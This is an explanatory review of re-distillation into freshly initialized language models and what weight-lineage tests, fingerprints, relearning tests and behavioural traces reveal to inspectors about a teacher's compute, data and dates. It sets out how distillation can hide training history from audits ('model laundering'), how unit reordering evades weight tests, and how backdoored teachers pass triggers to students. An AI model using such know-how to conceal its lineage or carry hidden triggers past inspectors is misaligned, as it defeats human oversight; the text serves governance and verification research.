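# Re-distillation into freshly initialized models: what a new student's weights and behavior reveal about its teacher's training

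## Distillation into a new model, and what an inspector wants to know

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to put much of a large model's skill into a smaller one that costs less to run. They can also distill a finished model into a new one that replaces it, which is called re-distillation. If the new model starts from random weights, its weights are not copied or adapted from the old model's, and its abilities were first produced in an earlier training run. An inspector who has only the new model may therefore find no direct record of how much computing power and what data went into producing those abilities.

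### Weights, training and compute

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers the function multiplies its inputs by. There are often many billions of them. Before training, the developer sets the weights to small random values, which is called random or fresh initialization. A model in this state predicts no better than chance.

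Training then runs through a large body of text. At each position the model gives its probabilities, and the training program compares them with the token that follows and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. The size of the error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The average loss per token over text outside the training set, called the cross-entropy loss, is the usual measure of how good a language model is, and lower is better. The first and longest run is called pretraining, and shorter later runs on chosen examples are called fine-tuning.

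Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that a model's training compute is typically proportional to its number of parameters times its number of training examples. The Commission treats 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly the amount needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, but it is a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

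### Soft labels and hard labels

In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position is the next token in the text, whereas in distillation the teacher provides the target, in one of two forms.

With soft-label distillation, the student tries to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token. If $p(a)$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $q(a)$ the student's, the loss at one position is

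$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log q(a),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a slightly more general version with a "temperature", a setting that flattens or sharpens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. They left it at 1, where the formula reduces to the one above, because that gave the best students.

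With hard-label distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it as if a person had written it. The student never receives the probabilities. If the teacher wrote token $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log q(y),$$

which is the ordinary pretraining loss applied to text from a different source.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and only three tokens are possible:

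| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Loss if this token is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The soft-label loss is 0.70 × 0.69 + 0.20 × 1.20 + 0.10 × 1.61, or about 0.89. Its minimum is 0.80, reached when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A single soft label contains both the right answer and the fact that the teacher gives Sydney twice the probability of Melbourne. Busbridge and colleagues list such ratios between wrong answers among the proposed explanations of why distillation works. A hard label is a single draw, most often "Canberra", which gives a loss of 0.69 and no information about the other two cities. If the developer samples many times from the teacher's probabilities, the average hard-label loss at this position is again 0.89, so both methods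 train the student toward the same probabilities. However, hard labels need far more text to convey the same detail, and the teacher's rare preferences may hardly appear in that text.

The two methods also go by other names. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) separates token-level distillation, which it traces to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015, from sequence-level distillation, which transfers whole outputs and goes back to Kim and Rush in 2016. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) equates sequence-level distillation with hard distillation. According to *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026), developers turn to hard labels because the strongest teachers are often closed and running one throughout the student's training is expensive. Both obstacles are less serious for a company that re-distills its own model,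 since it holds the teacher's weights and can read every probability. An inspector therefore cannot assume either method in advance.

### Three starting points for the student

The term "distillation" specifies where the training targets come from, but not the student's state before distillation begins. That state matters at least as much to anyone looking for traces of earlier training.

In most cases in the news, the developer fine-tunes an existing pretrained model on a teacher's outputs. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), describes a typical example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, on which they further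 trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba had already pretrained that student's 72 billion parameters before the researchers trained it on o1's answers. The name of a released model can obscure where its weights came from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has DeepSeek's R1 as its teacher, but its weights began as Qwen's. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) sorts NVIDIA's Nemotron models by ancestry and puts one built on this distilled model in the Qwen group.

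A less common method distills into a partly damaged copy of a trained model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, developed it as a way to remove unwanted abilities. They first trained a model to suppress an ability, then made the student by shrinking that model's weights and adding random noise:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

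Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $N$ is random-initialization noise, $\beta$ sets the noise's strength, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The student is an exact copy when $\alpha = 0$ and a fresh random model when $\alpha = \beta = 1$. In between, it keeps some of the old weights mixed with noise, and distillation repairs the damage. The method is attractive because repairing a damaged model takes less compute than training one from scratch.

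Distilling into a model with random weights is the remaining case, and the question of a hidden history is hardest here. Busbridge and colleagues call this distillation pretraining when it replaces ordinary pretraining, and they name Google's Gemma and Gemini among the model families that have benefited from it. Because the method is established in industry, its use is not necessarily a sign of concealment.

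Lee and colleagues also isolated the effect of a student's starting weights. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. The English-only model then served as teacher for two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both trained until their outputs matched the teacher's almost perfectly on English and Korean text. The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher. So although the two students had nearly the same outputs before fine-tuning, the first had kept something from its starting weights that helped it relearn Korean. A similar test with arithmetic showed the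 same pattern. These models are very small by current standards, but the comparison is clean, and there is no obvious reason for the result to reverse at larger scale.

Most published experiments on distilled language models use fine-tuning. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes fine-tuning smaller open models on the reasoning of frontier models as routine, and *Where Did This Sentence Come from?*, which studies how much of a distilled model's reasoning comes from its teacher, treats fine-tuning as the typical form of reasoning distillation. Results from fine-tuned students can overstate or understate how well a test would identify the teacher of a freshly initialized student. A test may link a fine-tuned student to its teacher only because both descend from the same pretrained model, or it may miss the real teacher because, on unfamiliar inputs, the student reverts to behavior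 learned in its own pretraining. A student trained from random weights shares no pretrained ancestor with its teacher and has no earlier behavior to revert to.

### What an inspector might ask

Suppose a law or international agreement restricts how developers may train AI models, and an inspector receives a model's finished weights. Four questions are likely to come up.

The weights alone are not enough to estimate how much compute went into a model. An inspector can count the parameters, but the Commission's rule of thumb also needs the number of training examples, which the file does not record. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* sets out two ways of estimating training compute, one from the hardware used and one from the model's parameters. The hardware method needs records of which chips ran and for how long, and the parameter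 method needs the amount of training data. The Centre, which is the Commission's research service, treats the verification of training runs, declared and undeclared, as a separate problem.

An inspector wants to know what data a model was trained on, when it was trained, and which other model it derives from. Copyright is one reason to ask about the data, and the AI Act already requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The training date would determine whether a model was allowed under any agreement that halted large training runs from a given day but let existing models stay in use. Companies have a commercial interest in which model another derives from, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors,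 as AsiaOne notes. Security teams also ask about this because a flaw in one model may recur in models derived from it.

A trace is any measurable property of the finished model that is relevant to one of these questions. Possible traces include the model's weights, its skill level, the latest events it knows about, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), its characteristic mistakes and the passages it can recite.

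### Which history counts

For a distilled model, all four questions have two possible answers, because "training history" can mean the student's own run or the whole chain of training that led to it. For example, suppose a teacher was trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on data up to 2025, and a student was trained on its outputs in 2026 with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The student's training compute is 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if only its own run counts, and more than ten times that if the whole chain counts. Its data is either text from the teacher or everything the teacher trained on. If a freeze on training began on January 1, 2026, the student is a new model when judged by its own run, but the continuation of an old one when judged by the whole chain.

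The Model Provenance Constitution, published by the networking company Cisco in 2026, defines when two models count as related. It defines provenance as "the verifiable derivation history of a model's trained weights". One model is linked to another if its developer started training from the other's weights, distilled from it, transformed it mechanically (by compressing it, for instance) or copied it exactly. Any combination of these steps also makes a link, so the student of a student is still related to the first teacher. Cisco calls distillation "indirect descent". Sharing an architecture, a tokenizer, training data or benchmark scores does not by itself make two models related. Under this definition, a student trained from random weights belongs to its teacher's line even though it copied none of the teacher's weights.

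The definition is less firm at two points that matter for re-distillation. Chang and colleagues, who work at Cisco and the company VAIL, explain that formal distillation creates a link between models, while training on synthetic data alone currently does not. But a hard-label student trains on text generated by a model, so a developer could describe the same run either way. Cisco also tells reviewers to treat two models as independent when the evidence is ambiguous, because a false accusation does immediate harm. It accepts official documentation, a direct check of the weights or authoritative outside analysis as evidence. A re-distilled model could therefore meet the definition of a descendant but be treated as independent if its developer published nothing. Chang and colleagues distinguish derivation, which is a fact about a model's past, from similarity, which is only a signal of derivation.

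Regulators have drawn the line elsewhere. The Commission's non-binding guidelines let a provider leave out the compute that trained a teacher, but they count the compute behind any weights the new model reuses and the compute spent generating private synthetic data. The student in the example above would probably stay under the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, whereas a fine-tuned copy of the same teacher would be over it. The guidelines also treat whatever a provider develops after its large pretraining run as the same model, and mention distillation as one of the techniques that blur the boundary, so if a company re-distills its own model, the result may legally count as the same model. New York's original AI safety law covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments removed that clause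 within months, in March 2026.

An inspector who wants to know how a capability was produced needs the training history in the wide sense, meaning the compute, data, dates and procedure behind the model, including those of any teacher. A developer could report the student's own run accurately and in full and still leave out nine tenths of the compute.

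## Three views of what a re-distilled model gives away

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much of a teacher's training history an inspector could recover from its student. One view is that re-distillation erases this history. Another is that the student's behavior preserves it, because the student copied behavior that the teacher's training produced. A third is that inspectors should rely on records of computing and of queries to models rather than on finished weights. Most of the researchers cited below were studying a related problem, such as copyright or the removal of unwanted abilities, and some of their results support more than one view.

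### Re-distillation wipes the record

The case for this view starts with the weights. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so they stay recognizably close to its parent's. A student that starts from random weights has no parent in that sense. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) develops statistical tests of whether two sets of weights are independent. The tests treat only the starting weights as random, so two models with different random seeds count as independent even if a developer distilled one from the other's outputs. By this definition, a freshly initialized student is unrelated to its teacher, and a finding of no link between them is correct.

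In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe a tool that compares the weights of open models to work out which derive from which. They call distillation "invisible to weight forensics by construction" and exclude it from all of the tool's verdicts. Their claim applies only to weights, and they list methods that build family trees from models' outputs as a complement to their own.

The argument also extends to abilities the teacher had but did not show. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues trained their bilingual model to suppress its Korean and then distilled it into randomly initialized students. Half of the bilingual model's training text was Korean, yet some of these students learned Korean almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the language. Lee and colleagues were studying safety and make no claim about hiding a training history. But their result can be read as evidence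 that distillation can hide one, since an inspector examining such a student would find little sign of the Korean half of the original data.

Work on image generators comes closest to stating this view. Auditors can often tell whether a generator trained on a particular picture, because models reconstruct their training pictures unusually well. *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether this still works after distillation. The researchers trained teachers on half of each of three image collections, held back the other half, and trained students only on pictures the teachers had generated. Three leading detectors beat chance on the teachers but were close to chance on the students. Li and colleagues call this a "model laundering" loophole, because a company could train a teacher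 on disputed pictures, release only the student and pass the audit.

### The student's behavior preserves the record

A teacher's outputs reflect its data and its training procedure. If a student matches those outputs closely, it also reproduces regularities that the developer never noticed or would have preferred to remove. On this view, an inspector can learn about the teacher's training from the student even if none of the teacher's weights were copied.

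The same image experiment also supports this view. Li and colleagues compared whole sets of pictures instead of single ones, and found that the students' pictures were statistically closer to the half the teacher had trained on than to the other half. A test based on that difference was almost always right when the disputed set consisted entirely of training pictures, and right about 92% of the time when only 30% of the set did. Accuracy was 83% with the smallest disputed sets, which had 600 pictures. The test cannot determine whether the teacher trained on a particular picture. It also needs a comparison set of similar pictures that the developer certainly did not use, which is hard to find for a commercial model. The students had the same architecture as their teachers, so the result may not hold for a language model built from scratch.

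There is similar evidence for language. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained small translation models on a larger model's translations and concluded that students inherit their teachers' "fault modes" along with their strengths. The students got stuck in repetitive phrases about 31% more often than models of the same size trained on the original translations, although the figure varied widely between language pairs. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students reproduce their own teacher's characteristic grammatical patterns on new prompts. The patterns remained after the researchers removed formatting markers that the students might have copied.

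Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) draw the broadest conclusion in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait, such as a preference for owls, from number sequences that the teacher generated and that have no visible connection to the trait. They call this subliminal learning. They conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and training data, and the processes that created them, as well as behavior, because models may inherit properties that are not visible in the data.

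This conclusion gives the view only limited support. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model or base models that behaved alike, and a student with new random weights would not normally meet that condition. Cloud and colleagues also recommend that evaluators look into a model's origins, which does not imply that those origins can be determined from the finished model. If a trait can escape behavioral tests, their recommendation is as much an argument for keeping good records as for examining the finished model.

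Other results show that students have recognizable styles of their own and are not simply copies of their teachers. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained classifiers to tell a teacher's text from its student's. Accuracy was about 75% for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and over 99% for a Mistral pair, where guessing would give 50%. This two-way comparison does not show whether a student resembles its teacher more than it resembles unrelated models, which is what an inspector needs to know. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compared several candidate teachers. They could identify the right one when they had an earlier checkpoint from the student's lineage, but found this very hard from the student alone. A freshly initialized student has only random weights from before its distillation,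 so an inspector would have to use some older or related model as the checkpoint.

### What the sampled outputs leave out

The disagreement arises because a student can match its teacher on some inputs and still have different weights or behave differently on other inputs.

For weights, this holds even if the match is perfect everywhere. Language models contain layers of hidden units, which are small intermediate calculations whose results the model adds together. Zhu and colleagues use the fact that reordering the units, along with the weights attached to them, leaves the output of such a layer unchanged:

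$$f(x;\theta) = f(x;\pi(\theta)) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

where $\theta$ is the set of weights and $\pi$ is any reordering. A layer with only ten hidden units has 3,628,800 orderings, all with identical behavior. No amount of output data can tell the student which of them the teacher used.

For behavior on other inputs, the result depends on what the developer sampled. Suppose the teacher shows some behavior on a fraction $r$ of the prompts, and the developer draws $n$ prompts at random. The chance that the behavior never appears in the student's training data is

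$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}.$$

If the behavior turns up once in a million prompts, a set of 100,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. With ten million answers, that chance falls below 0.01%. The choice of prompts matters as much as their number, because a behavior that appears only in Korean conversations has $r = 0$ in a set of English mathematics problems. One example may also be too few to learn from. Dankers and Raunak found that their students reproduced very little of the text the teacher had been least confident about.

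These figures apply to hard labels. With soft labels, a tendency can reach the student without ever appearing in a written answer.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested how much difference this makes. They trained some teachers further on the questions in GPQA, a science benchmark, and gave others a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the teacher refuse any request containing certain trigger words. Students then trained on either number sequences or answers to Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions. In each case they received either the text alone or the teacher's full probabilities. The table gives averages over four students.

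| Student's training | GPQA accuracy | Refusals when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Number sequences, text only | 29.4% | 1.1% |
| Number sequences, probabilities | 28.2% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary instructions, text only | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary instructions, probabilities | 31.1% | 57.5% |

The backdoored teachers refused at least 99% of triggered requests, but almost none of this behavior passed to students trained only on text. Mansurov and colleagues explain that a broad property changes the teacher's probabilities in many places, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present. The 57.5% figure comes from the most transferable of four triggers. That trigger consisted of common words such as "name" and "many", so parts of it could easily occur in ordinary instructions.

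The backdoor result is much clearer than the benchmark result. The GPQA test set has 198 questions, so a gain of three points is about six more right answers. For the smallest student, number sequences from a teacher with no benchmark training produced more than half of the same gain. On a second science benchmark, ARC-Challenge, that student gained far more from the benchmark-trained teacher, but neither Gemma student improved by more than a point.

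All of these students were already pretrained and came from the same model family as their teachers. A model with random weights that trained only on number sequences could not read a GPQA question. To learn language from its teacher, it would need vastly more varied text than a fine-tuning set contains. That would make $n$ in the formula above very large, so the teacher's common habits would almost certainly appear in the data. Rare behaviors that depend on unusual prompts could still be missing. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, likewise states that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain. Even a high-scoring student can differ from its teacher, and *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that the size of the difference depends on the choice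 of data and training method.

### The evidence lies outside the model

Even a test that perfectly identified a student's teacher would leave most of an inspector's questions unanswered, such as how many FLOP were used to train the teacher and when that training began. Because these are facts about past events, people who hold this view would look for them in records made at the time.

Harack, Trager and colleagues come closest to stating this position in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They list distillation among the problems that remain even when inspectors have full access to a model, its training inputs and its intermediate checkpoints. They write that testing for distillation "might be very difficult" because the training run could use standard algorithms and an ordinary amount of compute. They prefer to base verification on AI chips, which are physical and therefore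 easier to control than data or algorithms.

Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about query records. Proving that training data did not come from another model might require tracking everything that all large models generate, which they consider probably infeasible. They suggest that regulators assume developers will distill and adjust the rules accordingly. AI companies do use query records on a smaller scale. According to Rawat and colleagues, the companies' existing systems for detecting distillation by outsiders rely mainly on request metadata and similar signals. A company that re-distills its own model sends no requests to anyone else, so the only query records would be internal.

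Proposals about what the law should count support the same conclusion. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list distillation among the loopholes in laws that use training compute to identify potentially dangerous models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, largely to close loopholes involving distillation. Neither work is about forensic evidence, but nobody can calculate that total from the student's weights, so such a rule depends on someone having kept records.

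The weakness of this view is that records cover only the times and places in which someone collected them. If a developer trained the teacher before monitoring began, or in an undeclared data center, there may be no outside record, and the finished model could be the only evidence.

### What each view predicts

The papers rarely give predictions for particular traces, so those in the table follow from the arguments above, applied to a student with random starting weights. A model's effective cutoff is the date its knowledge actually extends to.

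| Trace | Re-distillation wipes the record | Behavior preserves the record | The evidence lies outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No link to the teacher | No link to the teacher | No substitute for training logs |
| Capability | Shows the skill reached, not the compute behind it | Unusual skill for the student's compute suggests a teacher | Fits many different compute totals |
| Cost of the second run | Too low to reveal the cost of the first | Suspiciously low for the skill reached | Chip records show it, and the first run only if they go back far enough |
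| Effective cutoff | Follows the date of the new run | Stops where the teacher's knowledge stopped | Dates the data at best, not the run |
| Tokenizer | New, with no link to the teacher | Often the teacher's own | Shows a reused file, which may be public |
| Errors and style | The student's own | The teacher's peculiarities recur | May suggest a teacher, but not its compute |
| Memorized strings | Lost unless the teacher wrote them out | Some recur, mainly ones the teacher produces readily | Show that some model saw the text, not when |
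| Traits not visible in the data | Lost | Pass only if the starting models behave alike | Too unreliable to replace records |

The first two columns both predict that no copied weights will be found, so finding none would not help to choose between them. The effective cutoff, copied errors and memorized strings are better tests because the two columns make conflicting predictions about them. Given the condition that Cloud and colleagues found, both columns predict that a freshly initialized student will acquire little or nothing of any trait that the data do not show.

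## Whether anything in the student's weights points back to the teacher

Inspectors who have two models' weights can usually tell whether a developer made one by modifying the other. They use weight-lineage tests, which look for similarities that separately initialized models would almost never have. In theory, these tests should find no such similarities between a teacher and a student that started from random weights. None of the studies of these tests described below made that comparison, so this prediction is based on how the tests work and on experiments with related models.

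### How a weight-lineage test works

Zhu and colleagues' main test depends on the order of a model's hidden units. Random initialization sets each unit's weights independently, so unit 5 in one model should not resemble unit 5 in a separately initialized one. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but leaves each unit in its place. If the units of two models match position by position, the models almost certainly share a starting point.

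For each layer, the test compares every unit in one model with every unit in the other. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that are proportional and near 0 for unrelated lists. It then pairs off the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and checks how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

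Here $h$ is the number of units and $d_i$ is the distance between unit $i$'s position and its partner's. Suppose a layer has four units. In a fine-tuned copy, each unit pairs with the unit in the same position, so every $d_i$ is zero and $r = 1$. In an unrelated model, units 1, 2, 3 and 4 might pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2. The squared distances then add up to 10, and $r = 1 - 60/60 = 0$.

With only four units, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 24 tries. Each such layer of Meta's Llama-2-7B has 11,008 units, which makes an accidental match practically impossible. The test converts $r$ into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well, and combines the p-values from all 32 layers. Zhu and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with other models of the same design:

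| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Starting weights | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Llama 2 | Below 10<sup>-307</sup> |
| Llemma-7B | Llama 2 | Below 10<sup>-307</sup> |
| Original LLaMA-7B | Random | 0.60 |
| Amber | Random | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | Random | 0.36 |

For unrelated models, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 0.36 and 0.60 are unremarkable. Llemma still matched Llama 2 after its developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. Across 21 models, the test identified all 69 related pairs. A simple comparison of the models' next-token probabilities was much less reliable. By that measure, CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than the unrelated Amber was.

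Training two models on the same data does not make their weights match either. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They tested the pair at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, and the p-values from the weights stayed between 0.64 and 0.82. Commercial models train on far more text, but if identical data produced matching weights, some sign should probably have appeared by then.

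### What the tests can find after distillation

The logic of Zhu and colleagues' main test covers a freshly initialized student and its teacher, though they did not run their tests on such a pair. If the developer had reordered the teacher's hidden units before distillation, the teacher's outputs would not have changed, so the student's training data and final weights would have been the same. The student's weights therefore contain no information about the order of the teacher's units, and the p-value will be as random as it is for two unrelated models. This holds for both soft and hard labels, and for any amount of training.

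The argument does not cover every test. Someone who copies a model can reorder its units to evade the main test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one that does not depend on the order. In many language models, each hidden unit computes two signals and multiplies them. The second test pairs the units of two models once by the first signal and once by the second, then checks whether the two pairings agree. In principle, it could link a student to its teacher if the student had developed the same hidden units on its own.

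A student's weights can point back to its teacher when the student is a single layer. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna-7B v1.5 and replaced one layer's block of hidden units with a new, randomly initialized block twice as wide. They trained the new block to reproduce the old one's outputs and kept the rest of the model fixed. They did this separately for all 32 layers, and each time the second test linked the new block to Llama 2.

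A complete student has much more freedom than one replacement block, which must accept the same internal signals as the old block and produce the same results. The student only has to match the teacher's final probabilities and can organize the steps in between differently. The closest available comparison is the two models trained on identical data, for which the second test gave values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027 at the four checkpoints. The last is low, but at least one of four random values would be that small about one time in ten. Running this test on a student and teacher after a full-length distillation would be worthwhile.

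Some published results that look like detections of distillation have another explanation. Zhu and colleagues' second test linked DistilGPT2, a small model distilled from GPT-2, to its teacher with a value of about 10<sup>-63</sup>. But they list the two models as dependent, which under their definition means that DistilGPT2 did not start from independent random weights.

The same problem affects two fingerprints from 2026 based on singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce each model to eight numbers and compare these between models. They report that the fingerprint is stable under "distillation-related modifications". Their only example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which scored 0.985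 out of 1 against a related Qwen model, while no unrelated pair scored above 0.229. The fingerprint identified the student's starting weights, which were Qwen's. It gave no information about the student's teacher, R1, which was not part of the comparison.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares the same student with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from. Their similarity was 0.999 on a coarse measure of the size of the weights in each layer, but only 0.401 on a finer measure that compares the main directions of the weight matrices. Training on R1's outputs had changed the weights considerably, but their origin could still be detected.

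The coarse measure also picks up similarities that do not come from copying. Models from the same series but of different sizes, which share a design and training process but not a pretrained checkpoint, averaged 0.650, compared with 0.311 for independently developed models. If a company re-distills its own model using the same design and training methods, the student might therefore score somewhat above average against its teacher, but this would be weak evidence. Chen and colleagues found that the unrelated Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.585, slightly higher than two Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Adding a little random noise to the weights cut the score for two Gemma models from 0.617 to 0.029.

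Such scores need a baseline from independently trained models. In July 2025, as Bin Adil and Aamir recount, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen. The group's method, described in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), compares how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer in each model. When Chen and colleagues applied a method of this kind to independently trained models, two of the pairs scored 0.928 and 0.956, so a score of 0.927 is not enough on its own to establish copying.

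*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* also treats a model as either a modified version of an existing one or one trained independently from scratch. A re-distilled student is neither, because its developer trained it from scratch but not independently. An inspector who reports that such a model is "independent" should say that this refers only to its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir note that two earlier projects, which reconstructed family trees of open models from their weights, also left distillation unsolved.

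A student's random starting weights may leave a trace. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that each random seed gives a model preferences for particular tokens, and that these remain detectable throughout later training. A freshly initialized student would have its own seed's preferences. These could help confirm that it came from a new run, especially if the developer had kept an early checkpoint, but they could not identify the teacher. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) look for the teacher by comparing image models' outputs, even though the student's weights are available.

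### Abilities that stay behind in the old weights

A model's weights can also contain abilities that its ordinary outputs do not show. Lee and colleagues studied whether these abilities pass to a student, and their experiments are the most direct evidence of what distillation does not transfer.

In their language experiment, described earlier, the first model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They call the English-only teacher the oracle because it shows what a model would be like if it had never learned the unwanted ability. In the arithmetic version, which used 300-million-parameter models, the first model learned all four operations and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction. All these models used scaled-down versions of Google's Gemma 2 design.

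The oracle had two students, and only the one with the old weights relearned the missing skill quickly. A badly chosen learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers tried ten rates for every model and recorded the best result at each stage. The relearning runs used about eight million tokens of Korean or two million of arithmetic.

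Developers who want to remove an ability rarely have an oracle, since training one means filtering all the original data. So the researchers also made teachers by suppressing the unwanted ability in the first model, using three existing methods:

- Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the unwanted material and to keep doing well on the rest.
- Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it sees the unwanted material.
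- Representation misdirection pushes the model's internal signals in a random direction on the unwanted material and keeps them close to the original elsewhere.

Maximum entropy raised the bilingual model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while its English loss rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that guessed evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.45, so the suppressed model's outputs contained almost no information about Korean. But it relearned Korean quickly, so much of the ability was still in its weights.

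Lee and colleagues distilled these teachers into students with random weights, using the original pretraining text, including the Korean. All of the students relearned the missing skill more slowly than their teachers did. The slowdown was smallest for the arithmetic student whose teacher was trained with representation misdirection. That teacher still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly, compared with 1.3% for the maximum-entropy teacher, and it had also lost more of its skill at addition and subtraction. The researchers suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher's training has separated the wanted and unwanted abilities poorly.

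An ability hidden in the teacher's weights therefore does not reach a fresh student unless the teacher's outputs express it. This also limits what a developer can hide, because the abilities that make a model worth keeping must appear in those outputs for the student to learn them.

Inspectors could fine-tune the suspect model on a skill it appears to lack and see whether it learns faster than a comparable model that never had that skill. Fast relearning would suggest that the student started from weights that already contained the ability. The test is hard to apply in practice because inspectors would need to know which skill to look for, have a comparable model that never learned it, and be allowed to train the suspect model.

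Relearning speed is only an indirect measure of what a student has inherited, because many things affect it. In the second set of experiments, the teachers gave distorted predictions on Korean text and the students learned to copy them. Some of the students' slowness may come from having to unlearn those predictions, which would not mean that they had inherited nothing. The oracle experiment is better evidence because the oracle had never learned Korean, which avoids this problem. Both sets of experiments used very small models, and the students had the same design as their teachers. In a much larger model, different skills may share more of their internal structure, and a student could then acquire part of a hidden ability while learning the visible ones.

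### Students that keep some of the old weights

Lee and colleagues also tested students made from damaged copies of the suppressed model. To damage a copy, they multiplied the old weights by $1-\alpha$ and added noise multiplied by $\alpha\beta$. They stopped training when the student regained 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted skill, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

They measured the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

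$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}},$$

where $P$ is each model's performance on the unwanted skill after relearning. A score of 0 means that the student relearns the skill as easily as the suppressed model does, and 1 means that it finds it as hard as the oracle does. In the language experiment, robustness rose almost in a straight line with the compute spent on distillation. Even $\alpha = 0.2$ made a noticeable difference there, whereas arithmetic needed about 0.55 or more. At the strongest settings, the students were as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the compute.

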